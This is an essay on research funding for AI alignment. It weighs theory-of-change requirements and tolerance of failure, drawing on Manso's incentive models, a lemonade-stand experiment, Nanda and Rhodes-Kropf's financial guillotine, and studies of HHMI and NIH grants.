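An ordinary theory of change wouldn't catch such projects, because it runs from the work to the good outcome and leaves out everything else the work might cause. The table for the deception probe, for example, had no row for harm. A funder would have to add a question, such as who else could use the result and for what. It could ask this only about projects with an obvious risk, much as a virologist who wants to make a virus spread more easily should have to justify the work more than one who wants to sequence it. But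 if nobody can foresee the benefits of fundamental research, as the argument from unpredictability holds, nobody can reliably foresee its dangers either, and the added question will mostly catch the obvious cases.

### Easy problems and important ones

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made another influential complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a postmortem. He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks they work on problems where they can make progress rather than the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

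Wentworth illustrates how this happens with two imaginary researchers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, how to get an AI to report what it actually knows. She comes to understand why it's hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AIs argue in front of a judge. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and carries on. After this happens enough times, the field consists of people like Bob. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, but he mostly assumes this and doesn't try to convince people who disagree.

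Funders can make this worse by renewing whoever has results after a year, which would be Bob. This is an argument against milestones and early termination, but it supports asking for a theory of change. Alice could much more easily explain why her problem matters than show results, and Bob would have to explain how his toy experiments bear on a system smarter than his judge. Wentworth's complaint is that researchers don't ask hard enough whether their work would help.

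Working on tractable problems may also not be a mistake. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that science advances quickly partly because scientists, unlike engineers or doctors, can choose problems they expect to solve and leave urgent ones alone. Wentworth doesn't think alignment researchers can wait for the important problems to become solvable, as Kuhn's scientists could.

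Braun (2026) continued the complaint about ambition in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, writing that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" and thanking people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that hadn't worked out. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, replied that he was glad about one such effort, the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad" for the field, because talented people could have done something else, and that its air of ambition had made the research worse. Ngo, however, considers interpretability one of only two robustly good areas. If a funder chose projects by theory of change, its decision on interpretability would depend heavily on whether it asked Ngo or Shlegeris.

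### Newton, Darwin and the missing failures

The argument that research benefits are hard to predict has a long history outside AI. Physics Today's *Should scientists and funders de-emphasize the impact criterion for research grants* asks who would have predicted that a notch in a fruit fly's wing would lead to a gene involved in human diseases from cancer to stroke. A commenter on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* had already used the argument to defend interpretability, citing electricity and Galileo "trying to justify the practical use of studying astronomy".

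Galileo repeatedly justified his work by its practical uses. In 1609 he showed the Venetian senate how his telescope could spot ships long before they reached the harbour, and got a large pay rise. He then spent years trying to sell Spain, and later the Dutch, a way for sailors to find their longitude from the moons of Jupiter. Newton's contemporaries also knew that better astronomy would be useful. Charles II founded the Royal Observatory to improve navigation in 1675, twelve years before Newton published his laws of motion. Ngo is right that none of them foresaw the largest effects, such as satellites and skyscrapers. But Galileo and Newton could each have given at least one plausible account of how their work would be useful.

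Darwin fits Ngo's argument better. His theory had no clear use, and he took more than twenty years to publish it, so a ten-year limit would have been a disaster. He was also rich, and his father paid for him to join the *Beagle*. The British government had sent the ship to chart the coast of South America, a project with a clear theory of change. Neither Darwin nor Newton applied for anything like a modern project grant, so their careers can't show how a funder's questions would have affected their work.

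The bigger problem is that the examples are all successes. Newton was as curious about alchemy as he was about gravity, and he wrote about a million words on it without achieving anything. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects start from curiosity and 100 from an intended use, and that nine of the ten great discoveries come from the projects that start from curiosity. Both kinds of project would then have succeeded 1 percent of the time. Shah's claim has the same weakness, because most progress may be incremental simply because most work is. To compare kinds of project, a funder would need to know how often each kind succeeds and how large its successes are, since a single *Principia* could be worth thousands of ordinary papers.

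### The case for a requirement

The best reason to ask for a theory of change is that writing one exposes weak links while they can still be fixed. An outside team with a deception probe might realise that no developer has agreed to try it, and look for one that will. The exercise helps even if the funder ignores the document when choosing whom to fund.

A theory of change also lets a funder compare projects that have nothing else in common. A probe and a theorem about how networks learn have no shared measure, but both are supposed to lead to safer systems, so the funder can ask where each is most likely to fail. The probe may stop working when attackers adapt to it, and the theorem may never apply to a real network. This doesn't produce a ranking, but it's better than comparing citation counts.

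A theory-of-change requirement can screen out research that mainly advances capabilities, but only if it includes the extra question about harm, and even then it probably won't work very well.

Accountability is a good argument for requiring funders to write down their own reasons for a grant, rather than requiring applicants to supply a theory of change. When a grant fails, an outsider can learn much more if the grantmaker recorded why she expected it to work. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its MIRI grants are useful for this. An outsider can't tell from an applicant's theory whether the grantmaker believed it, or whether she chose the project because a friend recommended it.

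### The case against

Applicants can invent a theory of change. A researcher who wants to study some odd behaviour in a small model will make up an explanation of how this will prevent a catastrophe if the funder requires one. If the funder ranks these explanations, it rewards fluent writers, and perhaps people who can fool themselves.

Ngo has since gone further in *What just happened?* (2026), where he criticises "pragmatic alignment", by which he means people who accept arguments about how to make advanced AI go well but almost never object when others misuse such arguments. He thinks they gave Sam Altman of OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the benefit of the doubt for years while both pursued power. People can apparently go from worrying about AI to building it through a series of individually plausible steps. This is a serious criticism of how people have used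 theories of change, but it is also a reason to publish them so that critics can attack each step.

A requirement could also favour fashionable agendas, because evaluators find a theory of change more plausible when they have heard it before. But agendas can become fashionable without a requirement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, commented under the DeepMind post that mechanistic interpretability had dominated for years and blamed a culture of "genius worship". If he is right, asking researchers about their theories of change might have helped.

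When funders require a theory of change, the harm they are least likely to notice is lost exploration. Some researchers who have a strange idea but can't explain how it would help won't apply. A funder can review the bad grants it made, but not the proposals it never received. This seems the strongest objection to the requirement, especially when the theory decides who gets the money. It would be weaker if a funder accepted "I don't know yet, but here is what I'd like to understand" as an answer.

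### What evidence would help

Alignment researchers disagree partly about values, such as how much danger to accept for a chance at a breakthrough, but mostly about facts that somebody could check.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can identify a theory of change for a great breakthrough in advance (Ngo) | What scientists wrote before a large, unselected set of discoveries, and how often they named the eventual use |
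| Thinking about impact leads researchers to shallower problems (Ngo) | An experiment that asks only some applicants for a theory of change and compares the projects they propose |
| Incremental work produces most progress (Shah) | Progress per project for incremental and exploratory work, counting the failures |
| The field does too much curiosity-driven work (Nanda's team) or too little (Ngo) | A count of current projects by type, and what each type has achieved for its cost |
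| Alignment research speeds up dangerous capabilities (Dai, Soares) | How often new AI systems use ideas from safety research, and how much those ideas improve them |
| Pressure for results draws people to easy problems (Wentworth) | What researchers switch to when they get stuck, on short grants and on long ones |
| Writing a theory exposes weak links | Whether the links that reviewers doubted are the ones that later failed |
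| A requirement favours fashionable agendas | The range of topics a funder supports before and after it adds one, compared with funders that don't |

The experiment on applicants would cost little. A fund with as many applicants as The Alignment Project could ask a random half of them for a theory of change, then have judges who don't know which applicants were asked rate every proposed project as exploratory or not. That would probably be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points between the two halves in the share of exploratory projects.

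## Why might tolerating failure produce more breakthroughs, and when would it not?

Wentworth's Alice gave up on an important problem after months without results. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Gustavo Manso, an economist then at MIT, worked out what kind of contract would get more people to attempt problems like hers. He was thinking mostly of company managers, but he gives academic tenure as one example of the kind of contract he recommends.

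### Paying people to explore

In research terms, the model has one researcher and one funder over two periods. In each period, the researcher can use an approach with a known chance of success, try a new one whose chance is unknown, or do next to nothing, which takes no effort and succeeds least often. The funder sees whether she succeeds or fails in each period, but not which option she chose.

The new approach starts as the worse bet, but after one success it looks better than the known approach, so she should use it again. If it fails, she should go back to the known approach. Economists call this plan exploration, and they call using the known approach both times exploitation.

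A funder can encourage exploitation, the use of a known approach, by paying for each success. That doesn't encourage exploration, because the known approach is the most likely to succeed early. In Manso's model, the funder therefore pays nothing for an early success unless a second one follows, in which case the reward is large. A failure followed by a success also earns something, since otherwise the researcher would stop trying after the failure.

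Sometimes the funder should even pay for the early failure itself. Let *p* be the known approach's chance of success, *q* the new approach's chance at the start, and *s* its chance once it has succeeded. Manso calls exploration "radical" if

(1 − q) / (1 − p) ≥ qs / p².

The left side is how many times more likely an early failure is with the new approach than with the known one. The right side is the same ratio for two successes. When the left side is larger, an early failure is better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried the new approach, and rewarding early failure can be the cheapest way to get her to try it.

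For his graphs, Manso uses a known approach that succeeds 50 percent of the time and a new one that starts at 30 percent and rises to 70 percent after a success. Doing nothing succeeds 25 percent of the time. If either approach costs the researcher one unit of effort per period, his formulas give these total payments:

| Results | Contract for exploitation | Contract for exploration |
|---|---|---|
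| Success, then success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Failure, then success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0.7 |
| Success, then failure | 4 | 0 |

The exploration contract pays a researcher less for succeeding and then failing than for failing twice, because a success followed by a failure is more likely when the researcher plays safe (25 percent) than when they explore (9 percent). These odds are only illustrative. Under them, exploring produces 0.86 expected successes and playing safe produces 1, so a funder who counted only successes wouldn't want exploration.

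The funder also has to make its promise in advance and keep it. Suppose it can only offer contracts for one period at a time. If it pays for success in the first period, the researcher uses the known approach, and if it pays for failure, she does nothing, since that's the easiest way to fail. With the numbers in the table, no series of one-period contracts will get her to explore. Short contracts work as well as long ones for exploitation.

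Feedback matters for a similar reason. Exploring is only worthwhile if the researcher learns whether the new approach worked before she chooses what to do next. If the funder can judge her results better than she can, it has to share its assessment without punishing her for poor results. But a funder that wants her to exploit known methods does better to withhold its assessment.

### Forgiving one failure

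A simpler example leaves out pay and effort, and assumes the researcher wants as many successes as possible. The known approach succeeds 55 percent of the time in each period. The new one either always works or never does, with a 40 percent chance that it always works.

| What the funder does | Expected successes, known approach | Expected successes, trying the new one first |
|---|---|---|
| Forgives an early failure | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 | 0.40 + 0.40 + (0.60 × 0.55) = 1.13 |
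| Ends funding after one failure | 0.55 + (0.55 × 0.55) = 0.85 | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 |

The researcher should explore if the funder forgives failure, but play safe if one failure ends her funding. The threat of losing funding reduces her expected successes either way, but it does so more if she explores, because she is more likely to fail and then can't fall back on the known approach. That fallback is worth 0.33 successes, which is more than the advantage of exploring. Feedback is just as important. If she had to choose her second approach without knowing how the first had gone, trying the new one would give her at most 0.95 expected successes.

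An advantage of 0.03 is tiny, and the example depends on the new approach having a 40 percent chance of working. Over two periods, the threat changes her choice only if that chance is between about 38 and 43 percent. She should play safe at 30 percent and explore at 50 percent, whatever the funder does.

The effect is much larger over a long career. Suppose she has ten years, and a review after the first year ends her funding if she has failed. Without the review, she should immediately try any new approach with more than about an 11 percent chance of working, because she'd have nine more years to use it. With the review, the chance has to be above about 40 percent. If her idea has a 30 percent chance, her best plan is to play safe for a year and try it after passing the review, like an academic waiting for tenure. Even if she plays safe, she has a 45 percent chance of failing the review,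 which would leave the idea untested.

The threat of losing funding doesn't always discourage exploration. In Manso's full model, it also keeps the researcher from doing nothing. If she much prefers exploring to using the known approach, the funder has to worry more about idleness than caution, and the threat can make exploration cheaper to fund. If the DeepMind interpretability team is right that researchers do too much basic science because they enjoy it, ending some grants early might do less damage in alignment than in fields where researchers prefer safe projects.

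The funder in Manso's model also sees only whether a project succeeds or fails, whereas a grantmaker can read drafts, look at code and talk to the researcher. Manso notes that a funder with some evidence of what the researcher is doing should base rewards on that evidence as well as on her results, and that a funder who could see her work perfectly wouldn't need to reward results at all. A grantmaker who follows a project closely can therefore tolerate failure after real effort without also tolerating a lack of effort.

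### Selling lemonade

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas in the laboratory, with 379 people in the main experiments. Each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's colour, price, sugar content and lemon content from over six million combinations. In a letter, the "previous manager" recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district, and mentioned that he had never tried selling anywhere else.

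Ederer and Manso randomly assigned players in a lemonade-stand game to different pay schemes and recorded where they were selling at the end. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade by the school. A player who moved there also had to change at least two other things substantially before profits caught up with those from the manager's strategy. Someone who only moved the stand would have seen profits fall and might well have moved back.

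| Pay (100 francs = $1) | People | Selling at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per round, whatever the profits | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from rounds 11–20 only | 47 | 80% |
| Half of the profits from rounds 11–20, but the game ends after round 10 if profits so far are under 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs in severance pay if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

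People who earned a share of all profits mostly made small changes to the manager's recipe. In the first ten rounds, they chose a location other than the business district 51 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people who earned nothing for those rounds. The second group made higher average profits over the whole game, at 111 francs a round against 96, but took home less pay.

The fixed wage is the closest thing in the experiment to a grant with no conditions, and it did worse than Manso's scheme. People on a fixed wage spent about 24 seconds on each decision, while the others spent about 30. They also took fewer notes, and they were still changing their strategy a lot in the second half of the game, when the others had settled down. They could explore without losing pay, but they had no financial reason to do it well. Scientists usually have other reasons, such as curiosity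 and reputation, so a research grant without conditions may work better than the fixed wage did in this game.

The threat of ending the game removed most of the benefit of forgiving early failure. Severance pay seems to have restored some of it, but the evidence is weaker. The last two percentages in the table exclude people whose games ended early, and when Ederer and Manso included them, the benefit of severance pay in finding the school was no longer statistically significant. They also deliberately set the 800-franc threshold low enough for people to reach it without exploring. The threat might have a different effect if a funder set a target that the known approach couldn't reach, because playing safe would no longer protect anybody.

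To check whether people took the pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people two of the schemes and had them roll a die for which one they would get. Of those paid only for late profits, 69 percent finished at the school, compared with 39 percent of those paid a share of all profits. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other universities have since registered a *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, planned for March 2025 to April 2026.

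A second game, with 30 people, was much closer to the worked example. Players looked for gold on a mountain that paid out half the time, or on a riskier one that either always paid out or never did. When the riskier mountain had a 35 percent chance of always paying out, 9 of the 30 tried it first if both periods counted towards their pay, and 24 did if only the second period counted. When the chance was 5 percent and only the second period counted, more than half the players stayed at home in the first period, and the employer's expected profit was about 59, compared with 76 under ordinary performance pay.

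Exploring raised profits in the lemonade game because Ederer and Manso had made the school a better place to sell. Players also learned their profits after every round, in sessions that lasted about an hour. An alignment researcher doesn't know whether a better approach exists, and may wait years to learn whether she has found one. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to incentives roughly as Manso predicted, but it provides little evidence about how much exploration a funder should want.

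### What a forgiving funder won't start

In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013), economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf argue that tolerating failure can lead to *less* radical innovation. They accept that people are more willing to try something risky if a failure won't end their funding. But a funder that has promised to keep paying will be more careful about which projects it starts, because it has given up the option to abandon them.

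Suppose a project has two stages that cost 1 each. It has a 10 percent chance of paying 15 at the end, and the first stage reveals whether it will. A funder that commits to both stages spends 2 and expects to get back 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, for an expected loss of 0.5. A funder that pays for the second stage only if the first shows the project will pay off spends 1, then has a 10 percent chance of gaining 15 − 1 = 14, for an expected gain of 0.1 × 14 − 1 = 0.4. A funder trying to get value for its money would therefore start this project only if it could stop after the first stage.

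At this price, a patient funder, who promises to fund both stages, needs the project to have at least a 13.3 percent chance of success, while an impatient funder, who can stop after the first, needs only 7.1 percent. Projects with chances between those figures get money only from the impatient funder, even though the people running them would much prefer the patient one.

In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, an entrepreneur will give up a larger share of her company to an investor who won't close it down, and the investor needs that larger share to cover the cost of continuing with failures. Some entrepreneurs can offer a large enough share, but those whose projects would be worth the least after an early failure often can't. Either an investor with a "sharp guillotine", who would shut the project down after an early failure, funds them or nobody does.

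Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that if most entrepreneurs are very afraid of failing, every investor may find it more profitable to promise patience, leaving no impatient investors to fund the most experimental projects. They suggest this helps explain why Europe and Japan produce so few radical start-ups, but their evidence is mainly anecdotal.

### When early results are informative

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call one project more experimental than another if there is a bigger gap between its value after a good first stage and its value after a bad one, with the chance of a good first stage and the overall expected value held constant. A project can be very risky without being experimental. If it has a one percent chance of succeeding but funders learn nothing from its first stage, the right to stop it early is worth nothing.

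Much theoretical alignment research may be hard to judge from early results. If MIRI was right that Open Philanthropy couldn't judge the quality of Agent Foundations in a short review, then another review after a year wouldn't have helped much, and Open Philanthropy would have given up little by committing several years of funding at once. Work on a deception probe is more experimental, so its early results are more informative. If the probe can't distinguish lies from honest mistakes on new examples, it has failed at something the whole project depends on.

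When the review after stage one is unreliable, stopping the projects that fail it can be worse than continuing them. Suppose the review never passes a bad project but wrongly fails half of the good ones. The next table shows the funder's expected gain with an accurate review and with this unreliable one, for prizes of 15 and 25.

| Prize | Review after stage one | Both stages promised | Stops after a bad review |
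|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Accurate | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| 15 | Misses half the good projects | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 25 | Accurate | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| 25 | Misses half the good projects | +0.5 | +0.2 |

With a prize of 15 and the unreliable review, the project isn't worth starting, whether the funder is patient or impatient. At least 71 percent of good projects would have to pass the review to make it worthwhile. With a prize of 25, the patient funder does better because a project is worth continuing even after a bad review. An impatient funder that ignored the review for this reason would be acting like a patient one. The argument against tolerating failure is therefore strong for projects that have a quick, reliable test but weak for those that don't.

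A good test can be worth millions of dollars. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, imagine a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $1 billion. Investing the whole sum at once loses $1 million on average. But suppose an experiment has a 10 percent chance of good news, which would raise the start-up's chance of success to 10 percent, while bad news would lower it to zero. After good news, the investment is worth $100 million − $11 million = $89 million on average, so an investor should be willing to pay up to 10 percent of that, or $8.9 million, for the experiment.

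They also warn that investors drift towards fields where experiments are cheap, regardless of what society most needs. Cloud computing made it cheap to test an idea for a website but did much less for biotechnology, which they suggest could be one reason why money is plentiful for apps and scarce for new drugs. Investors who do this are searching under Wentworth's streetlight. An alignment funder who insisted on a quick test would probably support a lot of work on probes and little on theorems.

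### Keeping the researcher and dropping the project

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different decisions. Manso asks what someone will try once she has funding, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf ask which projects a funder will be willing to start. In *Innovation Policies* (2017), a later version of their paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a trade-off between encouraging experiments after committing money and being willing to fund experimental projects beforehand.

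Studies of people who already have funding can't show which effect is larger. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found that biologists on failure-tolerant Howard Hughes awards produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similar scientists on government grants, but this comparison doesn't show whom a tolerant funder turns away.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf contrast two doctoral programmes, describing Chicago as having a reputation for cutting many students after their general exams and MIT as graduating most of the students it admits. They suggest that Chicago can therefore take a chance on unconventional applicants, while MIT has to prefer conventionally strong ones. By the same logic, an alignment funder who promises five years of support will tend to choose people with excellent records. Coefficient Giving's base grant to Resolution fits this pattern,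 given Geoffrey Irving's record, but a single grant is weak evidence. An unknown researcher with a strange idea might have a better chance of getting six months' money from a funder who is prepared not to renew it.

Tolerance also means slightly different things in the two models. In Manso's model, the researcher abandons the new approach when it fails, and the funder keeps paying her while she does something else. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's patient investor keeps paying for the failed project itself. A funder can therefore stop a project and still protect the researcher.

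In the example with a prize of 15, a funder that stops after a bad first stage expects to gain 0.4, and it stops 90 percent of the time. It could pay the researcher up to 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 after each failure and still break even. If a stage is a year's funding, that is about five months' money to live on while looking for a new idea or a new job. The lemonade experiment gives some reason to think this kind of severance pay would make people braver. It won't help if the researcher wants to continue the failed project because she thinks the review was wrong, as MIRI presumably would have.

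A funder might also offer different terms to different projects. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf doubt that many can, because patience usually depends on reputation, culture or law, and applies to everything a funder supports. This seems less true of philanthropies than of companies. Coefficient Giving, for instance, has made a much firmer promise to Resolution than to the founders in its Tailwind programme. Still, researchers talk to each other, so ending a few grants abruptly might frighten people whose own grants are safe.

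Philanthropies and governments also have more freedom because they don't need to make a profit. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use this to explain how universities and government laboratories can tolerate a lot of failure and still produce radical work. An alignment funder can count benefits that it will never be paid for, which is like raising the prize from 15 to 25. But its budget is still limited. If the early review is accurate, promising to fund both stages wastes 0.9 per project on average, whatever the prize, and that money could have started other projects.

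Neither model contains a theory of change. Manso's researcher never has to explain why a success would matter, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's investor and entrepreneur know from the start what the project could be worth. Their results are about paying for performance and stopping early, so they give no direct reason for or against requiring a written theory. But a funder that wants to keep the option of abandoning a project has to decide in advance which early result would justify stopping, and a written theory might help by showing which later steps depend on that result. If the researcher can't name any such result, the funder would do better to judge the whole project at the start than to schedule a review after a year.

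## Do scientists given more time and freedom make more breakthroughs?

To test Manso's theory about tolerating failure, Azoulay and colleagues compared American biologists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a rich private research charity, with similar scientists who depended on R01 grants, the standard project grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). People who want to fund "people, not projects" have treated the HHMI scientists' greater success as vindication.

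### How HHMI's terms differ

An R01 grant pays for a particular project. In the period Azoulay and colleagues studied, it typically lasted three to five years, after which the scientist had to compete for renewal or lose the money. HHMI appointed most of its scientists for five years and encouraged them to drop whatever wasn't working. It also brought in eminent scientists to criticise their research. If HHMI ended an appointment, it gave the scientist two more years of funding so that she could look for other money without closing her lab. This was similar to the severance pay in the lemonade experiment, but more generous.

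In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects through an ordinary R01 grant. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, knowing that his funding would end if he had nothing to show in time. Four years later the reviewers renewed the grant, writing, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. His case shows that determined scientists can explore on short grants, but nobody knows how many others dropped such projects when reviewers advised them to.

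HHMI's funding also had conditions. Universities nominated candidates, and a panel examined their records and plans. To renew their appointments, scientists submitted their five best papers from the past five years and a short research proposal for the next five, then gave an oral defence. The average HHMI scientist published 29 papers in the first five years, so with a limit of five, sheer quantity didn't help.

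HHMI was lenient at the first review. It dropped 11 of 71 scientists, and publication records made no measurable difference to who stayed. The second review was stricter. HHMI dropped 17 of the remaining 60, and each extra paper among the top 1 percent by citations was associated with a chance of renewal about 5 percentage points higher. After two terms, or ten years, about four in ten scientists had lost their appointments. HHMI also required a written plan throughout, so its success is not an argument against asking scientists where their work is going. However, the plan was much shorter than an R01 application, and HHMI didn't hold anyone to it.

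### What happened to 73 biologists

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. These prizes paid about a third as much as an R01 and couldn't be renewed, so the winners still needed NIH money to keep their labs going.

The two groups weren't equal to begin with. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1 percent by citations, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They first estimated each person's chance, *p*, of winning an HHMI appointment, based on publications, NIH funding, sex, degree, career stage and type of lab. They dropped four HHMI scientists whose records were too good to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance, which left 69 and 348. Each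 remaining prize winner then got a weight proportional to

p / (1 − p).

Someone with a 50 percent chance of appointment has a weight of 1 and counts nine times as much as someone with a 10 percent chance, who has a weight of 0.11. This makes the weighted group look more like HHMI's.

They also compared how much each group *changed* after the appointments, which removes any advantage that stays constant over a career. The raw averages give a rough idea of how this works. HHMI scientists went from 8.5 top papers before to 12.5 after, an increase of 48 percent, while prize winners went from 3.7 to 4.2, an increase of 14 percent. HHMI scientists therefore ended up with about 30 percent more top papers than they would have had if they had grown at the prize winners' rate. The more careful estimates adjust for age and calendar year as well:

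| Method | All papers | Top 5% by citations | Top 1% by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the groups without weighting | +52% | +108% | +162% |
| Compare the groups, weighting the prize winners | +25% | +67% | +126% |
| Compare changes over time, without weighting | +19% | +34% | +44% |
| Compare changes over time, with weighting | +39% | +55% | +96% |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the estimate in the last row, the source of the famous claim that HHMI nearly doubles a scientist's breakthroughs. Even that estimate is imprecise because the study included so few scientists, and its standard error implies an increase of anywhere from about 23 to 215 percent. By all four methods, the effect was larger for the best papers than for papers in general.

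HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that ranked below their own worst earlier paper. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that they were taking more risks, since if the panel had merely picked rising stars, those scientists shouldn't have produced more flops. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both groups averaged about 3.5 flops each before any adjustment, and HHMI scientists published more of everything. Azoulay and colleagues had no before-and-after estimate for flops, but in the direct comparisons between the groups, HHMI scientists had 31 to 41 percent more flops and 25 to 52 percent more papers overall, so the share of papers that flopped may hardly have changed.

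The topics the HHMI scientists wrote about are better evidence of exploration. The keywords on their papers from before and after appointment overlapped about 10 percent less than the prize winners' did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Some told the economists that they had moved to a new disease or laboratory animal straight away, while others had waited until their first renewal.

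HHMI's scientists took four or five years to pull ahead. For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate, and the prize winners may even have been slightly ahead. A funder who checked the results after three years would have concluded that the extra freedom made no difference.

### What else could explain the difference

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, thought the 96 percent figure was "perhaps too good to be true". He looked through the works that had cited the study, over 400 by then, and couldn't find any that tried to look for flaws in it, so he tried himself.

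His main objection is that HHMI may have been good at spotting people who were about to do great work. He compares this to picking fund managers. Among the 100 funds with the best returns over the past five years, some managers are skilled and others, with equally good records, were lucky and will soon fall back to average. Similarly, if HHMI's panel could tell skill from luck by reading papers and questioning candidates, the scientists it chose would do better than others with matching records even without HHMI's funding.

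The panel wouldn't have to be especially good at this. As an invented example, suppose everyone in both groups has published five top papers, and the exceptional scientists will publish five more while the lucky ones will publish two. If 80 percent of HHMI's choices and 30 percent of the matched prize winners are exceptional, HHMI's scientists will later average 4.4 top papers and the prize winners 2.9. HHMI's scientists would then publish 52 percent more top papers even if HHMI's money and terms had no effect. The actual matching was certainly incomplete, because the model Azoulay and colleagues used to predict appointments explained only about 16 percent of the variation. Ricón also noticed that the prize winners' output of highly cited papers declined after the appointment date, as it would if many of them had been lucky.

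Azoulay and colleagues admit they can't rule this out. They reply that similar panels of senior scientists chose the prize winners, and that universities nominated HHMI's candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't simply apply. But the prize panels chose people at the very start of their careers, when it was harder to tell who was good. And as Ricón points out, universities presumably knew what HHMI liked.

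Ricón trusts the 44 percent estimate more than the 96 percent one, because he thinks the second is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the 44 percent estimate is the more vulnerable one. They weighted the 96 percent estimate because HHMI tended to appoint people who had just had an unusually productive few years, and an unweighted comparison can mislead when the two groups were already following different trends. They are probably right about the statistics, but weighting can't correct for anything the panel saw that the economists didn't. The true effect is probably positive but well short of a doubling.

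HHMI scientists also had more money. Ricón estimates that an HHMI appointment is worth roughly $1 million a year, while the average R01 in 2007 paid $225,000 a year in direct costs. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI scientists didn't publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. That comparison may be unfair to HHMI if really original ideas are scarce and more money doesn't produce proportionally more of them, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to consider what else the money could fund.

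Prestige seems to matter less. According to Grant's *The HHMI Bump*, Azoulay and other colleagues later checked papers that HHMI scientists published just before their appointments, when HHMI couldn't have affected the research. Other scientists cited these papers 12 percent more than expected. That would push some papers into the top 1 percent, but not nearly enough to double the number there.

Good students may also have sought out HHMI labs. The 73 HHMI scientists trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group trained 90. If a lab's best work comes from its students, part of HHMI's success may have come from attracting talent that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A funder couldn't reproduce that advantage for every lab.

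Even if HHMI's terms caused the whole difference, we can't tell which of them mattered, because HHMI changed the grant length, the first review, the feedback, the freedom to switch projects and the wind-down money all at once. A funder who copied only the five-year term might see little benefit. The difference in length has also shrunk since then. Ricón found that fewer than 10 percent of R01 grants now last three years or less.

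### Does NIH penalise risk?

If HHMI's freedom did help, one likely reason is that ordinary grants discourage risk. Scientists think so. In a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a private programme, 78 percent said they would change their research significantly if grant agencies didn't constrain them. But hardly anyone had checked whether NIH's reviewers penalise risky work until Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*. A cycle is one round of R01 funding, after which the scientist can compete for another, and NIH renewed 45 percent of them.

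No single number captures how risky a piece of research is, so they used four:

- **Extreme outcomes:** the gap in citation rank between the best and worst papers from the grant.
- **Disruption:** how far later scientists cite a paper from the grant without also citing the older work it drew on, which suggests that it replaced that work.
- **Pivoting:** the share of keyword pairs that the scientist hadn't used in the previous five years.
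- **Standing out:** the share of keyword pairs that appear in nobody else's proposal among those that the same NIH panel and institute funded that year.

They then compared the riskiest tenth and the safest tenth of grants with the rest, adjusting for factors including the scientist's age, citations and past funding, the institution, and the panel.

| Measure | Safest tenth, renewal rate against the middle | Riskiest tenth, against the middle | Gap | Gap relative to the middle group's rate |
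|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 points | −4.4 points | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Disruption | +8.9 points | −2.2 points | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | +4.1 points | −2.8 points | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Standing out | +2.7 points | −1.3 points | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

Risky grants did worse by every measure. For disruption, though, most of the gap comes from NIH favouring the least disruptive work, and the most disruptive grants did a little better than those just below them. The penalty for risk has stayed roughly constant over the years and was no smaller at a grant's second or third renewal.

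NIH was less likely to renew the grants of scientists who moved into a new area, even when they had proposed the move in their original applications and NIH had approved it. So reviewers weren't just punishing people for departing from the plan.

NIH did reward novelty, which Azoulay and Greenblatt measured as the share of keyword pairs that no one had used more than three years earlier. Grants with a higher share were more likely to be renewed, and this reward was about as large as the penalty for risk.

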